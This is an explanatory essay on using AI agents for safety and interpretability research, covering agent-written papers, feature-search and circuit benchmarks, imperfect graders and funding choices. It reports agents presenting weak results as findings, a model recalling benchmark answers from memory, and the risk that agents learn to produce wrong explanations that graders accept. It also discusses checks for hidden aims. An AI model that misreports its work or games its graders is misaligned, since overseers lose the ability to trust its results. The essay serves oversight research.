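The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results.

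Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, the study suggests that a reliable grader may not be enough if an agent can't work out how to respond to a bad grade. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same problems that the human authors later raised. The agents needed to change their approach, but they mostly added caveats.

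Interpretability falls between these two cases, because researchers can grade parts of it automatically. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents search the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for the one that best matched a concept, such as Portuguese. The agents wrote their own test sentences. The researchers then measured whether the chosen feature was active on the right texts and whether steering with it made the model express the concept.

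The best agent scored 93 out of 100 for distinguishing texts that contained the concept from other texts, close to the 99 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent score was 31, compared with 58 for the experts' features. Agents therefore found features that correlated with a concept much more reliably than features that could produce it.

They also misread their own experiments. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 chose one that was more active on its English test sentence (4.5) than on its Portuguese one (3.8). It did better with "cat", where it rejected a feature that was also active on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". These tasks had a known concept and an expert's answer to compare with, but an investigator looking for a hidden aim has neither.

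Even expert answers can be a poor standard for grading. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains what the parts of a circuit do, and compared its explanations with published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human researchers. But Claude, the model behind it, could reproduce at least one of the published circuits from memory and guess plausible answers for others. Some published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word fragment, but the head attended most to that fragment in only 42% of 150 examples.

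When Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the experimental data with scrambled data, the agent did much worse, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. They also proposed a check that needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Groupings made by human experts did better on this check than random ones. However, this check can show only that two heads do similar work, not that anyone has described the work correctly.

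Imperfect graders can still be useful. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI agents developed tools for interpreting data, and language models graded how easy the tools were to interpret. Higher grades correlated with better performance on later tasks, though nobody tested whether people found the higher-graded tools easier to understand.

### Should funders leave work for AI, or pay for the checks it will need?

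Funders can respond to rapid progress by saving money for work that AI won't be able to do. If a set of software proofs costs $10 million today and will cost $1 million in two years, a funder who waits could spend the other $9 million on training auditors, negotiating access with companies, or working out what it would mean for a model to have a hidden aim. This is a version of Ord's point that later tools may make today's work easier.

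The strategy depends on predicting what AI will be bad at, and such predictions have often been wrong. If AI soon learns to do open-ended interpretability research too, the funder will have paid people to do slowly what AI could have done for less money a little later. She can afford that mistake, but it would be worse to leave work for AI that it never learns to do, or learns to do only after the danger has arrived.

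Another response is to build the checks now, before automated research needs them. If AI agents produce 1,000 explanations of a model, of which ten are right, and people have time to check 50 at random, they will find an average of 0.5 right ones. An automatic grader that passes every right explanation and rejects 99% of the wrong ones would leave about 20, so people could check them all and find all ten right ones. If the grader rejected only 90% of the wrong ones, about 109 would pass, and checking 50 of those at random would find between four and five right ones on average.

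The numbers would be worse if the agents learned to produce wrong explanations that the grader accepts. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem with human reviewers, because training an AI on people's approval removes only the mistakes people notice.

They also warn about counting evidence twice. Suppose ten studies conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong rises to at least 20%. Studies by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, so a hundred more of them might add little evidence.

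Random human checks can catch common errors but are likely to miss very rare ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that experts review a sample, perhaps 5%, of the explanations an automated system produces, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged. With 100,000 explanations, a mistake that affects 1% of them would appear about 50 times in the sample. But if only three explanations concern a dangerous hidden aim and all three are wrong, the sample has an 86% chance of including none of them. To target those cases, reviewers would need some idea of where to look.

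Under both responses, people will probably have to do much of the work of building a grader for explanations, because the grader is itself hard to grade, and AI is unlikely to make that work cheap soon. The responses differ over routine work and interpretability. A funder who wants to leave work for AI would put off building ordinary proof and testing tools, and would pay people to explain models by hand for as long as AI can't. A funder who wants checks in place would build those tools before the automated research begins, and would pay people to create models with known hidden aims, keeping the answers unpublished so that AI systems can't memorise them.

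The 2026 results somewhat favour funding checks. Anthropic's agents made progress within hours on problems people already knew how to measure, so each good new measure could let agents do a large amount of cheap research on a safety problem. The rejected papers are a reason to keep funding human researchers too, since critical reviews didn't help the agents rethink a bad plan.

Checks are also much less useful if they arrive late, because agents will optimise for whatever scores exist and developers may rely on the results when they decide whether to release a model. People can add better benchmarks for deception and sycophancy now. They can also build test cases and prototype graders for hidden aims, but no grader can certify a model until researchers make the missing finding that certification depends on.
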